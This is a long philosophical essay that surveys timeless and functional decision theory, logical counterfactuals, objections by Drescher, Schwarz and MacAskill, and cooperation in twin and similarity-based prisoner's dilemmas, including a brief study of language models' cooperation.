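Yudkowsky answers that the agent does not yet know which outputs are impossible. While nobody knew whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, mathematicians could reason sensibly about what would follow if it were false. He borrows the phrase "impossible possible worlds" for scenarios that contain a contradiction the reasoner cannot see. An agent that is still deliberating is in the same position about its own decision. It may be able to guess its decision, but it does not know the decision as a logical fact so long as further thought might change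 its mind.

He thinks CDT agents have no such excuse. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem may know that the Predictor's simulation runs the same computation as it does, and still imagine taking one box while the simulation took both.

No observation can settle which suppositions are right, since they concern decisions nobody makes. Yudkowsky proposes a kind of test, and the causal theorist can reply with another, but each test suits its own side's understanding of "if". Yudkowsky's test is to try the other option once, out of curiosity. A TDT agent that did this would find what it had predicted, whereas a CDT agent that took one box would find a million dollars it had not expected. The causal theorist can reply that the proper test is for some force unknown to the Predictor to make the player take one box. A player who had been going to take both boxes would then find box B empty.

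An agent that doesn't know what its computation will output can suppose different outputs without noticing a contradiction, but its ignorance doesn't determine what else would be true in each case. Yudkowsky gives no method for assigning probabilities to the outputs of unfinished computations, and says that for the moment "ask a human mathematician" will do. For a Predictor that is very accurate but not perfect, he draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc", because causal diagrams suit physical mechanisms better than relations between mathematical statements.

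### The five-and-ten problem

One could try to fill the gap by having the agent prove what follows from each of its options. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. Contributors to LessWrong discovered it in the early 2010s, and Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant gave it a standard form in *Embedded Agency* (2018).

An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and wants only money. It knows its own source code and the rules of the situation. It searches, up to some generous limit, for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The "if" is that of formal logic, where a conditional is true whenever its first half is false.

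Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose that the agent finds a proof of S.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. Therefore, if the agent can prove S, S is true.

The agent's proof system can carry out these steps too. By Löb's theorem, which a later section explains, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. So if the search goes on long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and S is true, but the claim about the $10 note is true only because the agent leaves that note on the table.

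TDT as Yudkowsky presents it uses probabilities and diagrams rather than this search for proofs, so the problem does not refute it directly. But it does weaken his appeal to ignorance, because the agent went wrong even though it did not know which note it would take until it had the proof.

### Drescher's digit of pi

Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, found a different problem in February 2010. He had asked Yudkowsky when a second computation counts as depending on one's own. Yudkowsky answered that it does if supposing various outputs for one's own computation lets one infer something new about the second's output. Drescher published a counterexample on LessWrong.

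Both boxes are now transparent. The Predictor knows from a perfect simulation whether you would take only the large box if you saw a million dollars in it. It has also picked a digit of pi too far out for you to calculate, and has computed whether that digit is zero. It puts the million in the large box if either you would take only that box or the digit is zero, but not both.

You look and see that the million is there. If you take one box, the first condition holds, so the digit cannot be zero. If you take both, the first condition fails, so the digit must be zero. You can therefore infer something about the digit from your output, and by Yudkowsky's criterion the digit depends on your decision. If you had a large bet that the digit was zero, TDT would have you take both boxes to win it.

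This is plainly wrong, since nobody can affect the digits of pi. If you were an agent who took both boxes on seeing the million, the digit would be the same, but the contents of the box might have been different. Gardner's version of Newcomb's problem, with a number on a piece of paper, is easier for TDT because it can connect the decision to which number the Predictor wrote down, without any number having to change from prime to composite.

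Drescher concluded that applying TDT requires knowing what would be different if one's output were different, and that what one can infer from the output is a poor substitute. But working out what would be different was what decision theorists wanted TDT for in the first place. In the prisoner's dilemma, an exact copy's computation obviously varies with one's own, but when the opponent is only somewhat similar, the decision whether to cooperate depends on working out whether the opponent's computation does too.

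### Proposed repairs

The best-known remedy for the five-and-ten problem is a rule that LessWrong writers call "playing chicken" with the universe. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not perform some action, and if it finds one, it performs that action. If the proof system proves only truths, the agent will never find such a proof, because finding it would make its conclusion false. The rule also prevents a proof of the misleading sentence S. From a proof of S, the agent could prove that it takes the $5 and therefore does not take the $10, and the rule would then make it take the $10. The remedy works only if the agent searches further for these proofs than for proofs about money.

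In 2019 Demski described a case, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, that defeats this kind of agent. A troll under a bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses because the agent's logic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0 and being blown up is worth −10. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its logic also proved something incompatible with this, which would make the logic inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So the claim that crossing leads to an explosion is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore doesn't cross, although its logic is sound and the bridge is safe. In a discussion of *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, its author agrees that the troll bridge is a problem for approaches that play chicken.

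Another line of work replaces proofs with probabilities. In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone can prove or refute them and improves those probabilities over time. This partly supplies the numbers that Yudkowsky left to a human mathematician, but not the counterfactuals. If an agent is nearly certain that it will not take the $10, its beliefs about what would follow from taking it may be badly wrong, and it may never correct them. Making it occasionally choose at random would give it the missing experience. But a Predictor or a copy may not share the result of the agent's random choice, so what the agent learns may not apply to its deliberate decisions.

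Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) starts from the view that no account of incoherent worlds can succeed, because reasoning about such a world eventually reaches the contradiction. Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, denies that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Before acting, an agent is uncertain what it will do and can ask what is the case if it takes a given action, but once it has acted there is nothing more to say about the other options. This removes the impossible worlds but leaves the agent with ordinary conditionals, which gave rise to the five-and-ten problem.

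The second alternative is to suppose that the agent had different source code. A program that takes both boxes is possible, so no contradiction follows. This also gives the right answer to Drescher's problem. If I were a program that took both boxes on seeing the million, the simulation would show this, the digit of pi would be the same, and the box would be full only if the digit were zero.

However, many programs would produce the other action. One could pick the program that differs from the actual one only in the present situation, but this choice is a convention, and one may also have to suppose that the programmer wrote something different. An agent with a copy has to suppose that the copy's code changed too. For programs that are merely similar, the proposal doesn't determine which of them change together, which is Drescher's question in another form.

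More recent work has tried to avoid the impossible supposition. In 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed a framework for learning agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe, and it can use its own behaviour to learn about others that run similar algorithms. They show that these agents can cooperate in some ways that conventional learning agents cannot. An agent that is uncertain about itself does not have to suppose that arithmetic is different. But it treats its acts as evidence, so it seems to face the objections to EDT, including the one about chewing gum.

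### Schwarz's referee report

The problem remained when Yudkowsky and Soares restated TDT as functional decision theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of their paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected the paper, he published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

Schwarz reads FDT as evaluating an act by supposing that FDT recommends it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and they leave open how to do it. Schwarz points out that mathematicians make such suppositions whenever they argue by contradiction, and that they then accept every consequence, including absurd ones. He also worries that an agent who supposes a false output would have incoherent probabilities. The agent presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false,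 so its probabilities would break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can take over James Joyce's mathematical foundation for CDT, since Joyce assumes that supposing an act leaves the agent with coherent probabilities.

Schwarz also asks what an agent should hold fixed when it imagines FDT giving a different recommendation. Suppose FDT recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. Schwarz asks whether an agent that imagines FDT recommending A in the first problem may assume that it would still recommend B′ in the second. If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem. He wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use the supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses A here", which could be true and raises none of these difficulties. This supposition is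 close to Taylor's proposal about source code.

He rejects the charge that CDT agents imagine impossible worlds. When such an agent considers taking one box, it can suppose that its decision function returns "one box", so the function and the act match. He seems right. If the agent knows that the Predictor used a simulation, it will have to suppose that the simulation malfunctioned, which may be very unlikely but does not contradict arithmetic.

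One of Schwarz's examples shows how odd it is to treat the past as depending on a present decision. I am deciding whether to have a child, and I know that parenthood would make me miserable. I have reason to think that my father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, I would probably not exist, and I would rather exist in misery than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that I have the child. FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents, who remain childless.

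A reader replied that if the father's choice is certain to match the son's, the story is impossible, because an endless line of earlier generations must have made the same miserable choice for the same reason. If the match is only likely, the reader argued, following FDT still makes one's existence more likely. Schwarz answered that he had meant the uncertain version, and that he could see no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. He grants that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a fairer test is which theory gives better results in a wide range of problems, however the agent came to be in them, but admits that he cannot prove this to someone who disagrees.

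Another reply, from a LessWrong user called dxu, concerned blackmail. According to Schwarz, someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never be in such a position again, should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to receive threats. Dxu objected that the person considering the demand might be the hypothetical victim whom the blackmailer imagines before deciding whether to make it, and that the decision to pay or refuse determines whether that person is the real victim or the imagined one. Schwarz was not persuaded. He thinks that how one got into a situation is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it. These exchanges are about whether FDT's recommendations are sensible. They do not address his other objection, that nobody has explained how to suppose a mathematical falsehood, which is more serious for TDT.

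### Control without causation

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues from a simple case that mostly avoids the technical difficulties. You are a deterministic program, and somebody has made a perfect copy of you, sent it far away and given it the same inputs. Each of you has a whiteboard. If you want certain words to appear on your copy's board, you can just write them on your own. You could not make the boards differ, even if you were offered ten million dollars to do it. No signal passes between you, and the copy may be too far away for light to reach it in time.

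Carlsmith concludes that you control what your copy writes, in the sense of "control" that matters for deciding what to do. He thinks CDT is mistaken because its followers weigh combinations of choices that cannot occur. He also applies the idea to the past. Your state on Monday, together with your program, fixed what you would write on Friday. If somebody had sealed away a duplicate on Monday and run it after you had chosen, it would have done what you did. So on Friday you decide what that state was always going to produce. You cannot change what happened on Monday, but in Yudkowsky's sense you cannot change the future either. Carlsmith thinks controlling the past need be no more mysterious than controlling the future, though he still finds the conclusion wild.

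Soares replied that the apparent magic comes from a faulty framing, in which "you" refers to a single body that somehow moves another one far away. If two bodies run the same mind on the same inputs, he sees no further fact about which one is you. "You" refers to both, and both move when you act. He also distinguishes a whole person from the much smaller procedure they use to make simple decisions. Two people might use the same calculation to choose a move in a simple game, even though they would never draw the same picture. Soares would not say that either person controls the other, because the calculation governs both. For the same reason, he does not think that he personally controls the past.

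Carlsmith expected to keep finding it strange. He identifies with his whole self, and if a squid-like creature ten light years away shared his decision procedure, he would feel as though he were controlling something else very far away. Soares conceded that this part of the disagreement might depend on how one defines "you".

The whiteboard example shows that something can depend reliably on a choice without being an effect of it. This does not require a theory of logical counterfactuals, since "if I write this, my copy will write it too" is true on any reading in which the two runs match. A causal theorist can accept that sentence and deny that it gives a reason to act, which is the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem. When only part of a mind is shared, as in most of the cases Soares is concerned with, someone must still specify which part counts and where else it runs.

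Soares also responds to the objection that real predictors make mistakes. He divides a problem into the case where the predictor is right and the case where it is wrong. He says the main theories all agree on how to combine the cases and on what to do if the predictor is wrong, so they can disagree only about what to do if it is right. A causal theorist should not accept this division. Once a prediction has been made, whether it is right depends on what the player now does, so assuming it is right already links the player's act to the prediction.

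### Causal decision theory and the laws of nature

CDT also has trouble with what to hold fixed. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) describes a bet on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **You take Bet 1** | win $10 | lose $1 |
| **You take Bet 2** | win $1 | lose $10 |

CDT recommends Bet 1 because you can't influence the past and Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false. But if determinism is true, anyone who takes Bet 1 makes P false and loses a dollar, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins a dollar.

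In 2022, Adam Elga turned this kind of case into a proof, which Melissa Fusco restates and then replies to in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023). Let D be a deterministic theory of the laws of nature that you are very confident in. Let H be the proposition that the early state of the world was one that, under D, leads to you raising your hand. You face two problems, and in each you can raise your hand or keep it down.

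| | Raise your hand | Keep it down |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem 1** | k dollars if D is true | k dollars if D is false |
| **Problem 2** | m dollars if H is true | m dollars if H is true, plus t dollars in any case |

In Problem 1 you should surely bet on the theory you believe, by raising your hand. Problem 2 is a Newcomb problem with the past in place of the Predictor, and CDT recommends keeping your hand down. Elga showed that no single set of probabilities supports both choices. Supposing that you raise your hand, let a be the probability that D and H are both true, and b the probability that H is true and D false. Supposing that you keep it down, let d be the probability that H is true and D false, and f the probability that both are false. D and H cannot both be true if your hand stays down, and D cannot be true without H if it goes up. Then:

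1. Raising your hand is better in Problem 1 only if a > d + f.
2. Keeping it down is better in Problem 2, however small t is compared with m, only if a + b ≤ d.
3. Together these give d + f < a ≤ d − b, and so f + b < 0, which is impossible for probabilities.

Intuitively, this is because the first choice treats the laws as fixed whatever you do, while the second treats the past as fixed. As in the consequence argument, if determinism is true, you cannot suppose a different act while keeping both the laws and the past, so a causal theorist has to give up one of them. This is less drastic than what TDT requires, since the laws or the past could have been different, but a product of two numbers could not.

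Joyce replied to Ahmed in 2016 that if D is true, you do not really face a decision, because one of your options is impossible for you. Joyce concluded that you may ignore the cases in which D is true. This saves the theory, but it means that someone nearly certain of D would have to choose by considering only cases she thinks very unlikely.

Fusco uses a feature of CDT called decision dependence. As you become more confident that you will perform an act, you also become more confident that a good predictor foresaw it, and this can change which act looks best. Suppose that you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If you are initially 75% confident that she expected you to stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. If you board the bus anyway, you become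 more confident that the money is in Secaucus, and by the time you arrive you are sure that you chose well. On Brian Skyrms's version of CDT, in which you deliberate by moving in small steps towards whichever act currently looks better, you would stay in Hoboken, while Fusco's version permits either choice.

In the second problem, the predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is $5 better at every stage. Someone could begin both problems with the same probabilities, stay in the first and go in the second. Fusco thinks Elga's argument overlooks this. Elga proves that nobody can make both choices using the same probabilities at the moment of acting, but the prizes may have led the agent to different probabilities by then. If the agent faces both problems at once, the payoffs add up to a new problem, which is a Newcomb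 problem only if t is greater than k.

The New Jersey cases support Fusco's reply, but it probably does not cover Elga's first bet. Let h be your final probability for H, however the prizes have affected it. If your act cannot affect the past, H has probability h whichever act you suppose. If you suppose that your hand stays down, D is false wherever H is true, so betting against D is worth at least k × h. If you suppose that your hand goes up, D can be true only where H is true, so betting on D is worth at most k × h. Raising your hand is therefore never better, whatever the value of h. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had done otherwise. She argues that the answer does not affect what to do in New Jersey, but it apparently does affect what to do in Elga's first bet.

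## Cooperating with a copy, and with someone merely similar

Yudkowsky's claim about cooperation is most plausible when a player faces an exact copy, and becomes harder to defend as the players become less alike.

### One computation, two moves

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player faces an exact copy of herself that receives the same inputs, and both know this. The payoffs are the standard ones from the game with the caps. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets 0.

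A TDT agent draws a diagram with one node for the output of its computation and an arrow from that node to each player's move. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky has the agent intervene on the output node, not on the physical act. The agent sets the node to "cooperate", follows the arrows, and finds that both players cooperate and it gets 2. It then sets the node to "defect" and finds that both players defect and it gets 1. Since 2 is more than 1, it cooperates. The agent doesn't consider the payoffs of 3 and 0 because neither setting leads to them.

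CDT recommends defecting. Soares and Fallenstein do the calculation with these same payoffs in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. A CDT agent intervenes on its own act, which leaves the copy's act unchanged. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is therefore better by 1 for every value of p, so two CDT agents both defect and get 1 each. An agent who foresees mutual defection still has no reason to cooperate, since it believes it would then get 0. Soares and Fallenstein share Carlsmith's objection that the two moves cannot differ.

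An EDT agent also cooperates with its copy, but for a different reason than a TDT agent. If it cooperates, the copy certainly does too, so cooperating would be better news than defecting.

TDT and EDT can recommend different choices when the players resemble each other for some reason other than running similar computations. Suppose that a gene inclines people to cooperate, and that two siblings either both carry it or both lack it but otherwise think differently. An EDT agent with no other clue to its genes will treat its own cooperation as evidence that its sibling has the gene, which may be enough to make it cooperate. A TDT agent cuts the arrow from the gene to its own computation when it sets the output, so its choice tells it nothing about its sibling, and it defects. This case has the same structure as the chewing-gum problem, and it means that TDT supports cooperation in fewer cases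 than EDT.

### Two Newcomb problems side by side

TDT treats the copy in the same way as the Predictor's simulation in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher David Lewis had already connected the two puzzles, although he drew the opposite practical conclusion. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, lets each prisoner take a transparent box that holds $1,000. A prisoner who leaves the box gets nothing for doing so, but his partner then receives a million dollars. Your own winnings are these:

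| | Partner leaves the $1,000 | Partner takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **You leave the $1,000** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take the $1,000** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem. The remaining difference is that your million depends on what your fellow prisoner does, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depends on a prediction about you. Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction need not come before your choice, provided your choice has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, so long as the million depends on a process whose result could have been used to predict your choice. One such process is simulation, which could mean putting a replica of you in a replica of your situation and seeing whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus.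 The most readily available replica is your fellow prisoner, who is in the same situation. You are also a replica of him, so there are two Newcomb problems side by side.

Your partner does not have to be a good replica for EDT to favour leaving the thousand. Lewis averages the probability that the two of you choose alike if you take the thousand and the probability that you choose alike if you leave it. EDT favours leaving it if this average is above (1 + s)/2, where s is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is measured in money, the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than chance. Under the standard payoffs, defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff and the other player's cooperation adds 2, so s is one half and the threshold rises to 0.75.

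Lewis would take the thousand in both puzzles, however certain he was that his partner would do the same, because his choice would not affect whether he got the million. He argues that anyone who takes one box because the Predictor is reliable should also cooperate with a reliable enough replica, and that anyone who takes both boxes should defect against a replica.

The argument needs two qualifications. In Lewis's version, taking the thousand gains exactly $1,000 whatever the partner does, but in many prisoner's dilemmas the gain from defecting depends on the other player's move, so his formula would need adjusting. Lewis also counts as a replica anyone whose choices are a good enough guide to yours, including someone who shares your irrational habits. For TDT, it matters why the choices match, and the siblings with the gene would not qualify.

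### Superrationality

Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of an idea from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985), Hofstadter described a game he had played by post and telephone with twenty friends. Each friend chose "C" (cooperate) or "D" (defect) once, and that choice counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter's letter told the friends to make as much money as they could for themselves, without trying to beat the others, and not to consult anyone.

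Fourteen defected and received $43 each. Six cooperated and received $15 each. Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate.

Douglas Hofstadter had reasoned that if logic alone determines the answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same one, just as a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in distant counties will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Rational players will therefore all cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get $19 each, so each should cooperate. He calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. Some readers suspected him of believing in telepathy. He answered that when the girl corrects her answer from 49 to 39, she changes her opinion of what the boy wrote without imagining that his answer has changed.

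Hofstadter also considered whether superrational players should randomise. With his payoffs, if two players each cooperate with probability p, each can expect 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is greatest at p = 1. With the standard payoffs, the expected payoff is 1 + p, so certain cooperation is again best. In some other prisoner's dilemmas, randomising is better. If a lone defector got 10 instead of 3, the expected payoff would be 1 + 8p − 7p², and two copies that randomised independently would do best by cooperating with probability 4/7. Each would then expect about 3.3, compared with 2 from always cooperating.

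Hardly any of the friends reasoned as Hofstadter had hoped. David Policansky's whole argument was that button D paid more than button C. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but he could not justify it because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Among the cooperators, Chris Morgan tossed a coin, and Charles Brenner did not want a scientific magazine to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's reasoning. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, inferred that about a third of the others would cooperate, and was almost exactly right. But he treated their moves as settled and defected.

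*Superrationality*, a message to a mailing list some twenty years later, counts Hofstadter's failure to persuade his friends and colleagues as evidence against the argument. His failure is weak evidence that the reasoning is invalid, because bright people can miss a valid argument. It is better evidence against his premise that the players would think alike. They did not, even though he had chosen them for their intelligence and told them all how bright they were.

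### The fallacy of the twins

Most game theorists think the argument is invalid. The economist Ken Binmore calls it the "fallacy of the twins". He accepts that two rational players in identical positions will make the same choice, but denies that this lets either of them ignore the outcomes in which their choices differ. To test whether a choice is rational, a player has to ask what she would get by changing it while the other player's choice stayed the same. Only mutual defection passes this test, so on this view rational players match because they all defect. Comparing only the matching outcomes would make sense if something forced the players to match, but they would then be playing a different game.

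This is a serious objection to Hofstadter. His premise that reason leads everyone to the same answer does not imply that they can choose what that answer is. The schoolgirl knows that the boy's answer will match hers, but she can't make 507 divided by 13 equal 49 by preferring it.

TDT has a reply that Hofstadter only hints at. The result of long division does not depend on how desirable each possible answer is, but the result of a decision procedure does, so a comparison between "we both cooperate" and "we both defect" can be one of the steps that determine the answer. TDT also starts from the narrower premise that these two players run the same computation on the same inputs, rather than that all rational players agree. For one of them alone to depart from the shared answer, the same program would have to return two different results. A hardware fault could make their moves differ, but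 that would not be a choice by either player.

Binmore can accept all of this and say that the twins are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the game by its payoffs. A game with these two moves is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. The twins' game satisfies this definition, since the table gives each twin's payoff in all four cases, including the two that never occur. But game theorists normally also assume that either player could make either move whatever the other did. If TDT is right about the twins, that assumption is false for them, and there is really only one choice, between a payoff of 2 each and a payoff of 1 each.

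If the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, TDT has not shown that cooperation is rational in one, but a selfish agent who meets her copy still has to choose a move, whatever the game is called. Binmore's objection is compatible with her cooperating if the two moves really cannot differ. Lewis would call the game a prisoner's dilemma and tell her to defect, so he, unlike Binmore, disagrees with TDT about what she should do. This is the same disagreement as the one over Newcomb's problem. Binmore's objection does limit how far the result extends, because when players choose independently, the argument for defection is as good as ever, and it holds under TDT too.

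### How similar is similar enough

Few people ever meet an exact copy of themselves. Suppose instead that the opponent runs the same computation as you with probability q. Otherwise its move has nothing to do with yours, and it cooperates with probability r. Altair, in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, represents this situation by giving the opponent's move two possible sources, one node for TDT's output and another for whatever else the opponent might be running. The expected values are:

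- Cooperating: qR + (1 − q)[rR + (1 − r)S]
- Defecting: qP + (1 − q)[rT + (1 − r)P]

Subtracting the second from the first shows that cooperating is better if

q(R − P) > (1 − q)[r(T − R) + (1 − r)(P − S)]

The left side is what you gain if the opponent is a copy, and the right side is what you give up if it isn't. With the standard payoffs, T − R and P − S are both 1, so the square bracket equals 1 whatever r is. The condition becomes q > 1 − q, or q > 1/2, so a TDT agent should cooperate if it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to run the same computation, and defect otherwise. If it knows the opponent always cooperates, q is zero and it defects.

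Other payoffs give other thresholds:

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | If independent opponents always defect | If half of them cooperate | If they always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (Hofstadter) | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| 10, 2, 1, 0 | 50% | 82% | 89% |
| $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 (Lewis) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A large reward for defecting alone raises the threshold, especially if independent opponents tend to cooperate. A large benefit from mutual cooperation lowers it. In the simplest case, cooperating lowers your payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, whatever the other player does, and is worthwhile if q × b > c. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, under which an animal's help to a relative can spread by natural selection if the relative's benefit, multiplied by their relatedness, exceeds the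 helper's loss.

The probability q is lower than the probability that the two moves match, since an independent opponent will sometimes match by chance. If q is one half, the average chance of a match, calculated as Lewis does, is 75%, which agrees with his threshold. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. Cooperating with it is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. At 70% it should defect.

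The formula also applies to Hofstadter's game, with q as the share of the other players who run your computation. If 30% of the rest cooperate for reasons of their own, cooperating earns you more only if q is above 39%, which means at least eight of the nineteen others must run your computation. None of the friends whose replies Hofstadter quotes reached cooperation by his argument, so a TDT agent who had known them well would have defected.

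Doubt is a bigger obstacle to cooperation in some larger groups. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf proposed a game in which twenty people can each press a button to get $100 for sure. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone presses, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is better only if there is more than a 10% chance that the other nineteen all hold back too. If they decide independently, each must be about 89% likely to hold back to reach that threshold. Hofstadter noticed that a small doubt can grow, because similarity makes cooperation less likely once a player hesitates and has reason to think that the others are hesitating too.

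### What makes two computations the same

All of these calculations assume that it makes sense to ask whether the opponent runs the same computation. The philosopher William MacAskill disputed this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours would not and omits it whenever ours would. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates the result, which is a different algorithm from ours. If the sign has the opposite meaning there, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that which algorithm a physical process runs depends only on how people interpret its inputs and outputs.

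The calculators are not much of a problem for TDT. One can draw arrows from a node for the sum to both screens and specify that the foreign screen shows the opposite sign. People who disagree about what the sign means can still agree about how each screen varies with the sum, which is all an agent needs to know to make a decision. Similarly, an agent facing an opponent wired to do the opposite of what it does can work out that cooperating would yield 0 and defecting 3, without first deciding whether to call the opponent a copy.

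Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a more general worry, arguing that almost any complicated object carries out almost any computation under a contrived enough interpretation. The usual answer is that an object runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states on other inputs. That excludes walls and rocks, but it doesn't settle how detailed the description of a computation should be. If the description of your decision includes every neuron, nobody else runs the same computation. If it is only "reasons well", a great many people do, but the description is too vague to determine a move.

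Comparing outputs or program texts does not help much either. CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, matches you whenever you cooperate, but it would have cooperated anyway. And as Soares and Fallenstein point out, an opponent may run your algorithm in an unfamiliar programming language or in deliberately obscured form. You need to know whether the opponent's output would have been different if yours had been, but this is the question about logical counterfactuals that Drescher's digit-of-pi example showed to be unsolved. Altair admits that nobody yet has an algorithm for placing logical nodes or choosing their probabilities.

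MacAskill also thinks FDT has implausible jumps. A physical process that merely correlates with your choice, as the gene for chewing gum does, could be altered little by little until it becomes a Predictor that models your reasoning. At some stage an agent following FDT must switch from ignoring the correlation to acting on it, although the change at that stage is tiny and the statistics stay the same. TDT could avoid the jump by letting q, the probability that the opponent runs the same computation, rise gradually. But if there is no fact about whether the opponent runs the same computation, it is unclear what q is the probability of. A defender could replace q with a degree of dependence between the two outputs, but someone would then have to say how to measure it.

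How we decide whether two computations are the same matters little for two runs of one program on the same input, which are the same on any reasonable account. It matters a great deal for people. Two people may share a rule for choosing in simple games, as Soares suggests, but they can still choose differently if their beliefs differ. Suppose Ann and Bob each cooperate if they think the chance that the other reasons as they do is above one half. Ann puts that chance at 60% and Bob puts it at 40%, so Ann cooperates, Bob defects, and Ann gets 0, although they followed the same rule. To rely on each other, they would also have to share the relevant beliefs, including their beliefs about each other.

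Hofstadter's trial suggests that such agreement is uncommon even among clever people with identical instructions. People also judge similarity badly. Jerry Burger and colleagues found in 2004 that people were more willing to help a stranger who seemed to share their birthday, though a shared birthday is no evidence of how the stranger makes decisions. So for two strangers playing once with the standard payoffs, q is probably far below one half, and under TDT they should defect. If cooperation requires giving up little and brings the other player a great deal, as with Lewis's million, TDT may recommend it even to strangers, but only if they have better evidence than a feeling of kinship for the small probability that they share a computation.

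Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies superrationality on a much larger scale. If the universe is big enough, it probably contains distant civilisations whose inhabitants reason as we do, and by taking their values into account we make it more likely that they do the same for ours. The size of the universe makes it easier to believe that such reasoners exist, but it doesn't determine which of them count as similar.

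### Players who see only how similar they are

Some theorists avoid the question of sameness by starting from a number that measures similarity. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) define an equilibrium for players who believe others may change their minds along with them. Suppose everyone in a symmetric game follows the same strategy, and one player considers switching. She assumes that each of the others would make the same switch with probability b, and would otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a "b-similarity equilibrium" if no switch would benefit her under that assumption. If b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. If b is 1, the players must adopt whichever shared strategy is best for all of them.

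With the standard payoffs, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b, which is less than 2 if b is above one half. A player who abandons mutual defection expects 2b, which is then more than 1. Full cooperation is therefore the only such equilibrium when b is above one half. The threshold for q is also one half, but b and q have different meanings. Here an opponent who does not switch keeps its original strategy, whereas in the earlier calculation it had an unrelated chance r of cooperating.

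In some games no such equilibrium exists for values of b between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues also point out that a causal theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will still defect. They offer the equilibrium concept mainly as a description of behaviour, and six of the nine language models they tested cooperated more as the stated similarity rose.

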